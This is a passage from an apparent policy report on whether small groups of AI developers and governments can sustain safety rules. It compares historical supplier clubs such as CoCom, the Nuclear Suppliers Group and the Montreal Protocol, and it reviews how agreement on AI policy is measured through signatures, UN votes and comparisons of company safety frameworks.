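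A delay longer than the lag is also harder to sustain. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, a member that still withholds its own loses customers while protecting hardly anyone. The group could choose delays shorter than the lag or try to bring in the leading open-weight developers, such as Moonshot and Alibaba. Joining would demand more of those companies than of OpenAI or Anthropic, because a closed developer can tighten a model's safeguards after release, while an open-weight developer has to decide beforehand whether the model will ever be too dangerous.

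### Middle powers as developers

New developers could also come from countries that now depend on American or Chinese models. Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies, which they call bridge powers, build frontier models together. They cite Airbus and the European physics laboratory CERN as precedents. Training a model costs the same however many people will use it, so countries that share one can each pay much less. They would also pool researchers and specialised data.

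The cost of a leading training run is projected to rise from $1.1 billion in 2026 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 specialised chips, for a total of about 500,000. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading American developers, was already using the equivalent of 615,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025. Newer chips are more powerful than the H100, so the gigafactories might provide more computing power than SpaceXAI had then, but more than a year later, and only if a single project could use all five.

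The evidence on talent is similarly mixed. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who left those other countries long ago, so it indicates how many researchers a joint project could try to recruit but is weak evidence of how many would come.

Woodward and Rogoyski are more doubtful that most countries can keep up. They estimate that the cost of leading models is multiplying by between two and three and a half each year. At that rate, if a project budgeted for today's leading models and took two years to build, matching the leading models at that point would cost four to twelve times as much. They recommend pooled regional capability as one of several protections, along with guaranteed access to foreign models, the use of open-weight models, and better basic cybersecurity.

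A successful joint project would threaten safety rules less than another company publishing the weights of a powerful model. Many of the governments likely to fund the project have already asked for mandatory testing, and Abecassis and colleagues hope the project would give its members more influence over international rules. Its members could still be tempted to skimp on safety if the project started far behind.

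### Acting first and admitting others later

Supporters of a small group reasonably reply that broad bodies are too slow. Chesterman recalls that when the UN discussed AI at its Summit of the Future in 2024, there was no appetite for an ambitious institution and no money for one. In February 2026, a summit in New Delhi produced a non-binding declaration. Mint's opinion article *With China and the US locked in an AI race* describes the declaration as empty language that dozens of countries can sign without changing anything. The article still urges middle powers to act, arguing that neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to lead on safety.

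The September call, which asked UN members to explore creating an institution, has led to little so far. That same week, the United States and China, neither of which had endorsed the call, agreed on their hotline for AI incidents. The hotline is a small step, but only two governments had to accept it.

A few developers also still reach most new capabilities first. A rule that binds them applies during the first months of a new danger, when defenders know least about it. Adding a hundred countries that have no frontier developers would do little to improve the rule in those months. This part of the reply is strong for rules about testing and reporting incidents, but weaker for rules against misuse, which have to keep working after the capability spreads.

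The group could also start small and admit others later, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group did when it grew from seven members in the 1970s to 48. It has plenty to offer newcomers, including chips, early access to models and help with testing. But newcomers need to trust that the access will last, and in June the United States showed that it could withdraw access within hours. They would also be joining under rules that others wrote, so the group would have to let them change some of those rules if it wanted them to support the rules and not only sign them.

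The group would have to admit new developers much faster. If open-weight developers are four to seven months behind, a group that takes two years to negotiate their entry will go without them for several generations of models. The group could instead write rules that apply automatically to any developer whose model reaches a given capability, but the developer's home government would have to enforce them. For a Chinese developer, that again requires Beijing's consent.

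In the meantime, broad bodies such as the UN could develop a shared account of the danger. This requires less agreement than a treaty, and it could give governments outside the group their own reason to enforce its rules. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that when UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September call, he also welcomed a report on AI safety and loss of human control from the UN's scientific panel on AI.

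### Evidence that would favour each side

The November rule on rented compute will test the consent argument. If Singapore, which endorsed the September call, checks data-centre customers thoroughly while governments with no part in any AI agreement accept customers whose owners are hidden, that would support the argument. The comparison should allow for differences in wealth and administrative capacity. If those governments enforce the rule just as well because they want American chips, consent matters less than its supporters think.

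The argument about entry would strengthen if the lag shrank on difficult tasks such as ExploitBench, or if developers in several more countries published models near the frontier. It would weaken if open-weight developers stopped publishing their most capable models. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading countries to press for this once open-weight models become dangerous enough. If Beijing imposed such a limit, a small group could control access to the most dangerous capabilities for much longer than seven months.

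## Whether united groups kept their rules in other fields

Small groups have tried before to control a dangerous or valuable product by agreeing on rules among its main suppliers. Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets conditions for selling nuclear equipment, the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium check orders for dangerous DNA. Companies have also formed price cartels, in which they agree to keep prices high. Cartels seek profit rather than safety, but economists have studied hundreds of them, so they provide the best evidence on why companies break an agreement.

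### CoCom

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began in 1949. By 1991 its 17 participants were Australia, Japan and every NATO country except Iceland (National Academies, *Finding Common Ground*, 1991). They kept common lists of arms, nuclear materials and civilian goods with military uses. A government that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc needed the others' consent. CoCom had no treaty and no penalties, so each government enforced the lists under its own law.

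CoCom members' worst public quarrel was over a pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In 1982 the United States, which had imposed sanctions over martial law in Poland, barred foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies from supplying the project. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour their contracts, and Washington eventually gave way. But the Europeans were resisting sanctions the United States had adopted alone, not the lists CoCom members had agreed on. At a ministerial meeting that same year, according to the National Academies, members reaffirmed CoCom's aims, started a full review of the list and called for national controls of "equal effectiveness".

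Secret sales damaged the rules more directly. Between 1982 and 1984, according to Wikipedia, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with eight computer-controlled machines for milling propellers. American officials believed the machines made Soviet submarines quieter and harder to find. CoCom learned of the sale in 1985 only because a man who had worked for a trading company involved in it wrote to the committee. CoCom had no penalty of its own. Japan prosecuted Toshiba Machine, and the Congress of the United States, CoCom's largest member, restricted both companies' access to the American market.

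In November 1993 the members agreed to close CoCom, and it ended on 31 March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, explains that an East-West focus was no longer the right basis for export controls after the Cold War. Former members kept many of the restrictions until the new arrangement replaced them in 1996, according to *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. The Wassenaar Arrangement has more members than CoCom had, including Russia, but each government decides for itself what to sell, and none can veto another's exports.

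When CoCom's members gave up their strictest rules, they were still close allies and still made most of the technology on the lists, but they no longer had the enemy that had given them a reason to withhold it.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has kept most of its rules even though its members trust one another less than they used to. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, seven major suppliers, including the Soviet Union, met in London (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). These seven were nearly all the states that could build nuclear weapons from scratch.

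*A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) describes how little formal organization the group's founders needed. They drafted their guidelines in a few weeks, published them in 1978 and didn't meet again until 1991. In between, the United States and the Soviet Union shared intelligence to stop South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. The Soviet Union also cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were exporting heavy water, a material used in some reactors, in amounts just under the 1,000 kilograms that triggered controls. Each superpower especially wanted to stop its own client states from building nuclear weapons, so both benefited from the rules even when the other wasn't watching.

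In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) added controls on dual-use goods after discovering how close Iraq had come to a nuclear weapon with the help of such imports. Its members also began requiring buyers without recognised nuclear-weapon status to open all their nuclear activities to international inspectors. India refused, but Russia shipped it reactor fuel in January 2001, although 32 of the NSG's 34 members had declared that this would break Russia's commitments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. The guidelines are voluntary and carry no penalty. Russia suspended supplies in 2004 and resumed them in 2006, when few members objected.

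By then the United States wanted to sell reactors to India too, and to build a partnership with it against China, so it asked the NSG to exempt India from the inspection rule. *India NSG Exemption* (2008) lists what India offered in return, including separating its civilian nuclear facilities and not passing on technology for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. Several smaller members resisted. According to Pacific Forum (2019), Austria and Ireland were the last to hold out, and the main obstacle was disagreement over whether the text should automatically end all cooperation if India tested another weapon. In September 2008, after American pressure, the members approved the exemption by consensus.

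China then announced that it would sell Pakistan two more reactors. It said an earlier agreement covered them but gave the other members no evidence. The United States objected, but Hibbs reports that the members as a whole no longer pursue the matter.

The exemption counts against the idea that unity protects rules, because members agreed unanimously to weaken this one. Disagreement has since helped protect the remaining rules, because China opposes admitting India and the NSG can't change its membership or guidelines without consensus. India was still seeking to join the 48-member group in June 2026, according to India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Officials told Hibbs they were confident that no member would knowingly supply a country trying to build a bomb. They were judging their own group, but some of them thought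 Russia and China had broken its guidelines in particular cases.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 has the strongest record of the five. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 governments responsible for two thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no early member had to bear the costs while most of the market stayed outside.

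The Montreal Protocol required members to stop buying CFCs from countries that hadn't joined, and later to stop selling to them. Countries outside the treaty therefore lost more trade as more countries joined. According to Barrett's analysis of environmental treaties, a large group needs a penalty like this, one that grows with membership. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes and gave them more time. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

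The rules became stricter as well as more widely accepted. Members first agreed to halve their use of CFCs, then decided within a few years to eliminate them. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, other governments helped pay to close its factories, and production there stopped in 2000. Atmospheric measurements let scientists check compliance without relying on government reports. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after Chinese authorities tightened enforcement.

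Producers had less to lose than these results suggest. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes and preferred one international rule to American limits that its foreign competitors could ignore. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the treaty brought large benefits without requiring its most powerful members to give up much.

### Gene synthesis companies

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from the American research consortium EBRC, describes how a Guardian reporter had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat in 2006. In 2009, five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Together, the five produced 80% of all synthesized genes, according to the trade publication GEN.

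Members of the gene synthesis consortium compare the complete sequence of every order with a database of regulated pathogens, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. They also screen their customers. The consortium had 23 members by 2022. EBRC reports that a company had to demonstrate its screening only when it joined. A member that later became careless could therefore go unnoticed for years.

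*Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites expert estimates that 20% of orders still go unscreened. The founders' 80% is a share of genes produced, so comparing it with this share of orders doesn't show whether screening has improved. But even a small unscreened share matters a great deal, because a person seeking a dangerous sequence needs only one company that doesn't check.

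The rule has lasted partly because it is cheap to follow. Free software can screen the sequences, although companies still need skilled staff to review suspicious orders. Hovde and colleagues, who favour mandatory screening, interviewed companies and scientists, and nearly all named uncertainty about what counts as good enough as the biggest burden. A company can't tell whether it is spending more than its competitors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered recipients of federal research money to buy only from companies that screen, which gives companies a commercial reason to screen that the consortium could not offer on its own.

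### Price cartels

Levenstein and Suslow's review of the evidence, *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), found that many cartels lasted, although economists have long expected them to collapse because each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others. Average durations in the large samples range from 3.7 to ten years, but many cartels broke up within a year and others lasted for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel went a century without a breakdown.

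In theory, a cartel is harder to sustain with more members. If n companies share the profit equally, each receives 1/n of it in every period, while a company that slightly undercuts the rest can take nearly all of it once. Suppose one breach ends the cartel for good. A company then keeps the agreement only if it values the next period at least

1 − 1/n

times as much as the present one. The threshold is 0.5 for two companies, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. In the earlier model of a safety rule, larger groups were easier to sustain when members saw breaches quickly. The results differ because a cartel's members divide the profit among themselves, while every developer benefits in full from another's restraint. AI developers would face both effects, since they share the danger but compete for customers.

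Cheating ended fewer cartels than this reasoning suggests. Levenstein and Suslow examined 50 cartels in 19 industries. New producers entering the market ended just over a third of these cartels, and bargaining problems ended about a quarter. War accounted for 15%, legal action for a little over 10% and cheating for less than 10%. In a separate sample of 29 cartels, 59% of breakdowns were attributed to cheating and disagreement, but that figure includes open quarrels as well as secret breaches, so the two findings are compatible.

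Members of successful cartels work hard to monitor one another. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, managers exchanged monthly sales figures, and a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. Retaliation may weaken cartels, or members may retaliate mainly when a cartel is already failing.

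The ability to retaliate still matters. When war stopped German bromine producers from exporting, the American company Dow Chemical began selling in the regions their agreement had reserved for the Germans, knowing they could no longer punish it.

### Cohesion compared with durability

| Group | Members | Share of supply | How breaches came to light | Penalty | What strained unity | What became of the rule |
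|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | 17 by 1991 | Most advanced technology outside the Soviet bloc | An informant, in the best-known case | None from the group; national prosecutions and American trade limits | Trade with the East, then the loss of the enemy | Ended in 1994, with a looser successor |
| NSG | 7, now 48 | Nearly all at the start | Intelligence and members' own announcements | Protests | Rivalry over India and Pakistan, reactor sales | Still in force, with a large exemption |
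| Montreal Protocol | Now every UN member | Most production | National reports and air samples | Loss of trade and funding | The cost to poorer countries | Became stricter and largely succeeded |
| IGSC | 5, then 23 by 2022 | 80% of synthesized genes in 2009 | No regular retesting | No formal oversight | Uncertainty about competitors' standards | Still in use, with about 20% of orders unscreened |
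| Price cartels | From two to dozens | Usually a large share | Sales reports and joint sales agencies | Compensation, sometimes price wars | New producers, changing conditions | Usually ended; the median is five to six years |

Unity helped every group adopt its rules, but it doesn't reliably predict how long the rules lasted. CoCom's members were more united than the NSG's are now, yet CoCom disbanded and the NSG still has its rules. Rules can also create unity. Many countries joined the Montreal Protocol because its trade limits and payments made joining worthwhile, and their membership made it harder for others to stay out.

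Control of supply is a better predictor of whether a group keeps its rules, but it isn't enough either. Cartels often failed when they lost control of supply, and the gene companies' rule is weakest where customers can order from non-members. But CoCom's members still had most of their control over supply when they stopped using it.

Outsiders weakened a small group's rules, as predicted, in only some of the cases. New producers broke up cartels. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), however, powerful members did more to weaken the rules than outsiders did, although governments outside the group had long attacked it as an illegitimate cartel. Including outsiders would not have stopped Russia, the United States or China from making exceptions for their partners.

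### Shared causes and missing groups

In each case, a separate factor may have produced both the unity and the lasting rules. CoCom's members shared an enemy in the Soviet Union, and their controls ended after it collapsed, even though the alliance survived. This suggests that fear of the Soviet Union had sustained the controls more than friendship had. CFC producers had substitutes, which made it easier both to agree on rules and to comply with them.

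A dominant member can have the same effect. Hibbs describes how the United States supplied much of the NSG's intelligence and arranged payments to persuade new members to accept its rules. American influence declined as the Cold War rivalry that had made Moscow cooperative was ending, so we can't tell from the NSG's history which of the two had kept the group united. The United States also led the campaign for the 2008 exemption, so a rule that depends on a dominant member is at risk when that member's interests change.

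In 1977 and 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union held talks on limiting sales of conventional arms and reached no agreement, although they were cooperating on nuclear exports at the time. General unity doesn't explain the difference, since the two governments were equally divided overall in both cases. Both feared new nuclear powers, which gave them a shared interest in nuclear export rules, but both also wanted to keep arming their allies with conventional weapons.

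Such failures rarely appear in studies of supplier groups, and leaving them out can make rules seem more durable and unity seem less important than they are. Suppose 100 groups try to agree on a rule, of which 40 are united and 60 divided. Thirty of the united groups and six of the divided ones adopt a rule, and half of each then keep it for ten years. A historian who looks only at adopted rules will find that half lasted, regardless of unity. But only 18% of all attempts led to a lasting rule, and the rate was 38% for united groups and 5% for divided ones. Cohesion may therefore strongly affect whether a group forms at all, even though it is only weakly related to durability in the five cases.

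The evidence on cartels is also selective. Levenstein and Suslow warn that successful cartels leave more records and attract more study. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* reports that, by most estimates, authorities uncover between 10% and 33% of cartels. Nobody knows whether undetected cartels last longer than the ones authorities find.

### When a broken rule is still alive

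Counting violations is a poor way to judge whether a rule has failed. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) distinguish two kinds of dispute in *Things we lost in the fire*. In a dispute over application, a state accepts the rule but denies that it covers a particular case. In a dispute over validity, a state denies that anyone should follow the rule. They argue that disputes over validity often weaken a rule over time, while disputes over application leave the rule itself unquestioned.

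Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, reached a similar conclusion from six cases. The four recent cases are the ban on torture, the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, the duty to prosecute under the International Criminal Court, and the moratorium on commercial whaling. The two historical cases are privateering, in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy trade, and the slave trade.

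The distinction fits the NSG. Russia justified its 2001 fuel shipment under a clause allowing exports essential for a reactor's safety, and China argued that an older agreement covered its sales to Pakistan. Neither claimed that suppliers should ignore inspections, so both were disputing how the rule applied, and the rule survived. CoCom's members, by contrast, decided in 1993 that the purpose of their controls no longer made sense, and soon replaced the controls.

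The 2008 exemption for India falls between the two. France, Russia and the United States wanted a unique exception with no criteria attached. That kept other countries from qualifying automatically, but it also made it look as though a powerful state could set the rule aside for a friend. Repeated exceptions can leave a rule with little effect even if nobody disputes its validity. Lesch and Zimmermann's *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion* (2025) also discusses other influences, including coercion, crises, precedent and legalisation, so the kind of dispute is only part of the explanation.

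A rule probably still has force if a government that breaks it feels obliged to offer an excuse, if others object, and if members apply it to the next case. An AI developer that says its model isn't capable enough to need a particular test is disputing only whether the rule applies. Rivals should worry more about a developer that calls the test pointless, even if it has not yet skipped one, because it is disputing whether the rule is valid at all.

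### How AI differs from the earlier cases

The older groups controlled things that are hard to copy. Russia could suspend fuel deliveries to India's reactors, and making more of the eight milling machines would have required a factory. CFCs also leave traces in the air. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place and may leave no trace. Chip controls resemble the older cases more closely, but they restrict the hardware used to build and run models rather than the models themselves.

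Private companies also hold the capability in AI, so the gene companies and the cartels are closer comparisons than the NSG. Gene companies cooperated openly on a rule that cost them little, while cartel members sustained costly restraint through intensive monitoring, usually in secret. If AI developers agreed to delay releases, competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel because it would restrict what the developers sell. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels became more likely to end after authorities stepped up enforcement in 1995. By contrast, a sample of Japanese export cartels with active government support lasted ten years on average, longer than any other large sample in their earlier review. The Japanese government may have chosen to support cartels that would have lasted anyway, but AI developers would at least need legal permission to coordinate.

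The leading AI products also change within months. The NSG could go 13 years without a meeting because reactors changed slowly, and the gene companies updated their 2009 screening protocol in 2017. A rule that names particular AI capabilities would need revision much more often, and cartels often failed when they had to renegotiate. The Montreal Protocol partly addresses this problem by letting members tighten the schedule for chemicals already on its list without every government ratifying the change, but they normally meet once a year. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so developers outside an AI agreement could usually match the models discussed at one annual meeting before the next.

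## How agreement on AI policy is measured

Researchers measure how far the leading AI companies and governments agree mainly by looking at which texts they have all signed, how governments vote, how similar their written rules are, and what companies do. These sources can lead to opposite conclusions about the same companies. Most safety norms for frontier AI are less than three years old, so there is much less evidence than for the older supplier clubs, whose unity historians can judge from decades of meetings, quarrels and broken promises.

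### Shared signatures

Signatures are the easiest evidence to collect. Suppose there are four safety texts, and each company's record has a 1 for every text it signed and a 0 for every text it didn't. Company A's record is 1, 1, 0, 1 and company B's is 1, 0, 0, 1. Two texts have both companies' signatures, and three have at least one. The Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of texts both signed by the number either signed, is therefore 2/3.

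Political scientists comparing the foreign policies of states often use the S score instead, which Signorino and Ritter introduced in *Tau-b or Not Tau-b* (1999). It is

S = 1 − 2 × (average disagreement),

where disagreement on a text is 0 if both did the same thing and 1 if they did opposite things. A and B differ on one text in four, so S is 1 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.5.

S counts more cases as agreement than the other measure does, because it includes shared refusals. A and B both declined the third text, so they made the same choice on three of the four texts, and 3/4 is higher than the other measure's 2/3. S is still the lower figure because its scale runs from −1 to 1, on which agreement three quarters of the time is 0.5.

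The difference grows when most actors sign very little. Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, recommended correcting such scores for agreement expected by chance. One correction, Cohen's kappa, takes the observed rate of agreement, subtracts the rate expected if each actor had signed as often as it did but at random, and divides the result by its maximum possible value.

| Record of two actors | S | Jaccard overlap | Kappa |
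|---|---|---|---|
| The four texts above | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| The same, plus six texts that neither signed | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Ten texts, of which each signed one, but not the same one | 0.6 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Ten texts, none signed by either | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |

The last row describes the roughly one hundred states that had joined none of the main AI initiatives, according to the UN's 2024 estimate. They agree perfectly with one another on the S score, although many probably never had a chance to sign.

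A shared refusal sometimes reveals a common position. For example, the United States and Britain both received the final statement of the 2025 Paris summit and rejected it, but the Jaccard overlap would ignore that. It is probably best to count a shared refusal only when both actors are known to have received the text and declined it.

### The Accord and the Paris statement

Two recent texts show how much the measurement of agreement depends on the lists of signatories. Six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and audits, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) names them. On 9 November, several governments and companies signed a statement in Paris on evaluating models and sharing information about incidents. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists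 nine companies.

| Signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Only the Accord | Google, Meta, Nvidia, SpaceXAI |
| Only the Paris statement | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Synthesia |

Two companies signed both texts and 13 signed at least one, so the overlap is 2/13, or 15%. The S score for the same 13 companies is −0.69, because 11 of them signed only one text. If the comparison also included 20 companies that had signed neither, S would rise to 0.33 and the overlap would still be 15%. Anyone who reports an S score for AI companies therefore has to justify their choice of sample.

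Even the official lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes a tenth company, Sakana AI, which lowers the overlap to 2/14, or 14%. It has six governments, while the Dutch list, published a day later, has nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The statement is still open to new signatures, so any figure needs a date. Company names also differ between sources. Mascellino lists Elon Musk's company as xAI, but CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) calls it SpaceX, so a program that matched names would treat them as two companies.

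The 15% overlap mostly reflects which firms attended each event, rather than deep division in the industry. The Accord was an American event, and several of the Paris signatories are small European firms that don't train frontier models. All five leading American developers signed the Accord and two of them also signed in Paris, an overlap of 40%, which is a more informative figure for the leading group. Even that figure is limited evidence of agreement, since no Chinese developer signed either text and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the American and Chinese governments did not join the Paris statement either.

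A missing signature can mean that a company objected, that nobody asked it to sign, or that its lawyers were still reviewing the text. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign. Microsoft signed in Paris six weeks later, so it can't have been against safety promises in general. A signature isn't much clearer, because it shows that a company found the text acceptable when it signed, but not what the company would give up to keep its commitments.

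### Voting records

Every member of the UN General Assembly can vote on every resolution, so measures based on these votes don't depend on who was invited. Votes also show whether a state opposed a resolution or abstained. When researchers calculate an S score from votes, they usually count it as full disagreement if one state votes yes and the other no, and as half if one votes yes and the other abstains.

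The drawback is that agreement then depends on what the Assembly happens to vote on. Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017) set out to fix this in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*. They assume that each state has a position on a line, called its ideal point, and that each resolution divides the line somewhere. In a simplified version with only yes and no votes, a state at position θ votes yes with probability

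Φ(β(θ − c)).

Here c is the position at which a state is equally likely to vote either way, β measures how sharply the resolution separates states on either side of c, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution.

Suppose one state is at 0.5 and another at −0.5, and β is 2. On resolutions with c = −2, which nearly everyone supports, both states vote yes more than 99% of the time and their S score is almost 1. On resolutions with c = 0, the first state votes yes 84% of the time and the second 16%, so they disagree on about 73% of votes and S falls to −0.47. A researcher using S would report a collapse in relations even though only the agenda had changed.

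To distinguish changes in states' positions from changes in the resolutions they vote on, Bailey and colleagues use resolutions that return in nearly identical form from one session to the next. If the text hasn't changed, the dividing line between votes for and against shouldn't have moved either, so a state that changes its vote has probably changed its position. This makes ideal points comparable across decades, which is not yet true of any measure of AI policy.

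Almost no votes in the UN General Assembly concern frontier AI. Ideal points estimated from these votes mostly describe how close a state is to the positions of the United States and its allies across all subjects, from disarmament to human rights. The Assembly's main resolutions on civilian AI in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, passed without a vote, so they add nothing to the estimates. Governments that disagree on most subjects can still share an interest in one rule, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear exports. The estimates also exclude companies, which don't vote at the UN.

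The method is still worth using for companies. A researcher could ask every leading developer the same questions each year, such as whether outsiders may test a model before release. Repeating the questions would let researchers compare companies' positions over time, as repeated resolutions let them do for states.

### Comparing company policies

Comparing texts gives a far more detailed measure of agreement than counting signatures or votes. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the most thorough comparison of frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, looked for nine elements in the policies of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025.

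| Element | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A timetable for tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full capabilities | 7 |

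The 12 policies contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%. Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. SpaceXAI has six. The average Jaccard overlap between pairs of the five leading American developers is 87% when measured on these elements, more than twice their overlap when measured on signatures to the Accord and the Paris statement.

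That figure probably overstates how much they agree. METR's first edition, published in August 2024, described what the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had in common, when no other companies had detailed policies. The later list has essentially the same elements, which helps explain why those three companies have all of them. A list based on the policy of the Korean company Naver, for example, might have made that policy look typical and the American ones incomplete.

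The pattern in the table is more useful than the total. Every company promises to update its policy, which is easy and may even weaken it, but fewer promise to stop development, which could mean losing the lead. Downs and colleagues would expect this, since states also agree most readily to commitments that require little of them.

Counting elements also doesn't show when a promise has been weakened. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for a company scorecard concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development. Seven months earlier, all four were among the eight companies that METR credited with conditions for halting development. A company that softened those conditions without removing them would still get the credit in a new edition.

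Counting shared words automatically would be worse, because it can miss the differences that matter most. "We will halt development if safeguards are inadequate" and "We may halt development if safeguards are inadequate" share seven of their nine distinct words, or 78%, but only the first is a promise. Similarly, the Dutch copy of the Paris statement lists verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy omits it. The passage is otherwise almost identical in the two copies, but verification is the hardest item on the list to agree on.

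### Comparing laws, and Chinese and Western promises

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, extends the comparison to governments. It covers nine texts up to June 2026: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require or recommend that developers have a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of their models, and reduce those risks.

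CSIS finds much less agreement on who and what the rules cover. The EU's thresholds for covered models are lower than the American ones, and the EU can also designate smaller models individually. American bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 or 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU also includes violations of rights and environmental harm. New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, whereas California and the EU vary the deadline with severity. Two laws could therefore impose the same four duties but apply to different models or treat the same accident differently.

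CSIS's sample is too narrow to support calling the shared duties an emerging global baseline, because six of the nine texts are American state bills and none is Chinese. The texts also aren't independent, since legislators borrowed from company practice and companies wrote their policies with legislation in mind. CSIS also reports that the stricter bills failed, while those that resembled existing company practice became law. California's vetoed S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and none of the newer state bills has that provision. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both the New York and California laws before they passed, although Illinois has since adopted it. The convergence is real, but it results partly from the loss of disputed provisions.

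The best comparison of Chinese and Western promises is Singer (2025), *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, published by the Carnegie Endowment. Singer compares the commitments that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed in December 2024 with the Seoul commitments, which 16 companies initially signed in May 2024. In both, companies promise to look for severe dangers by attacking their own models, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to create teams responsible for safety. Some of the language is identical, and Singer thinks the Chinese text was directly inspired by the Seoul text.

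Only one company, Zhipu, appears to have signed both texts, although they closely resemble each other. The overlap in signatures is therefore 1/32, or about 3%. A researcher who looked only at signatures would have found almost no common ground between Chinese and Western developers. Singer adds that the organisers of the Seoul commitments had approached Chinese companies, and that the companies' absence didn't necessarily mean they weren't interested. He thinks Chinese institutions often prefer to adopt foreign ideas through a domestic initiative first.

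But the similarly worded commitments differ in an important way. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, meaning levels of danger a company promises not to cross, and on what it will do if it reaches them. The Chinese commitments put more weight on protecting data and infrastructure, and have a specific line on open-source models. Both include testing, but only the Seoul commitments cover in much detail what should follow a bad result. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for its AI industry.

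The two sets also have different backing. The Chinese commitments came from an industry alliance guided by the ministry responsible for industry, and earlier pledges from that alliance had become the basis for regulation. A promise with weaker wording might therefore be harder for a Chinese company to ignore, which the wording alone would not show.

### When similar levels mean different dangers

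Companies that have thresholds may still disagree on where danger begins. METR's comparison quotes the lower and higher levels that OpenAI and Anthropic each defined for help with weapons. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that contained its definitions.

| Level | Who receives the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
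| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Creating or obtaining a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and deploying it |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody | An expert developing a highly dangerous new threat, or a model with equipment producing a regulated or new one unaided |
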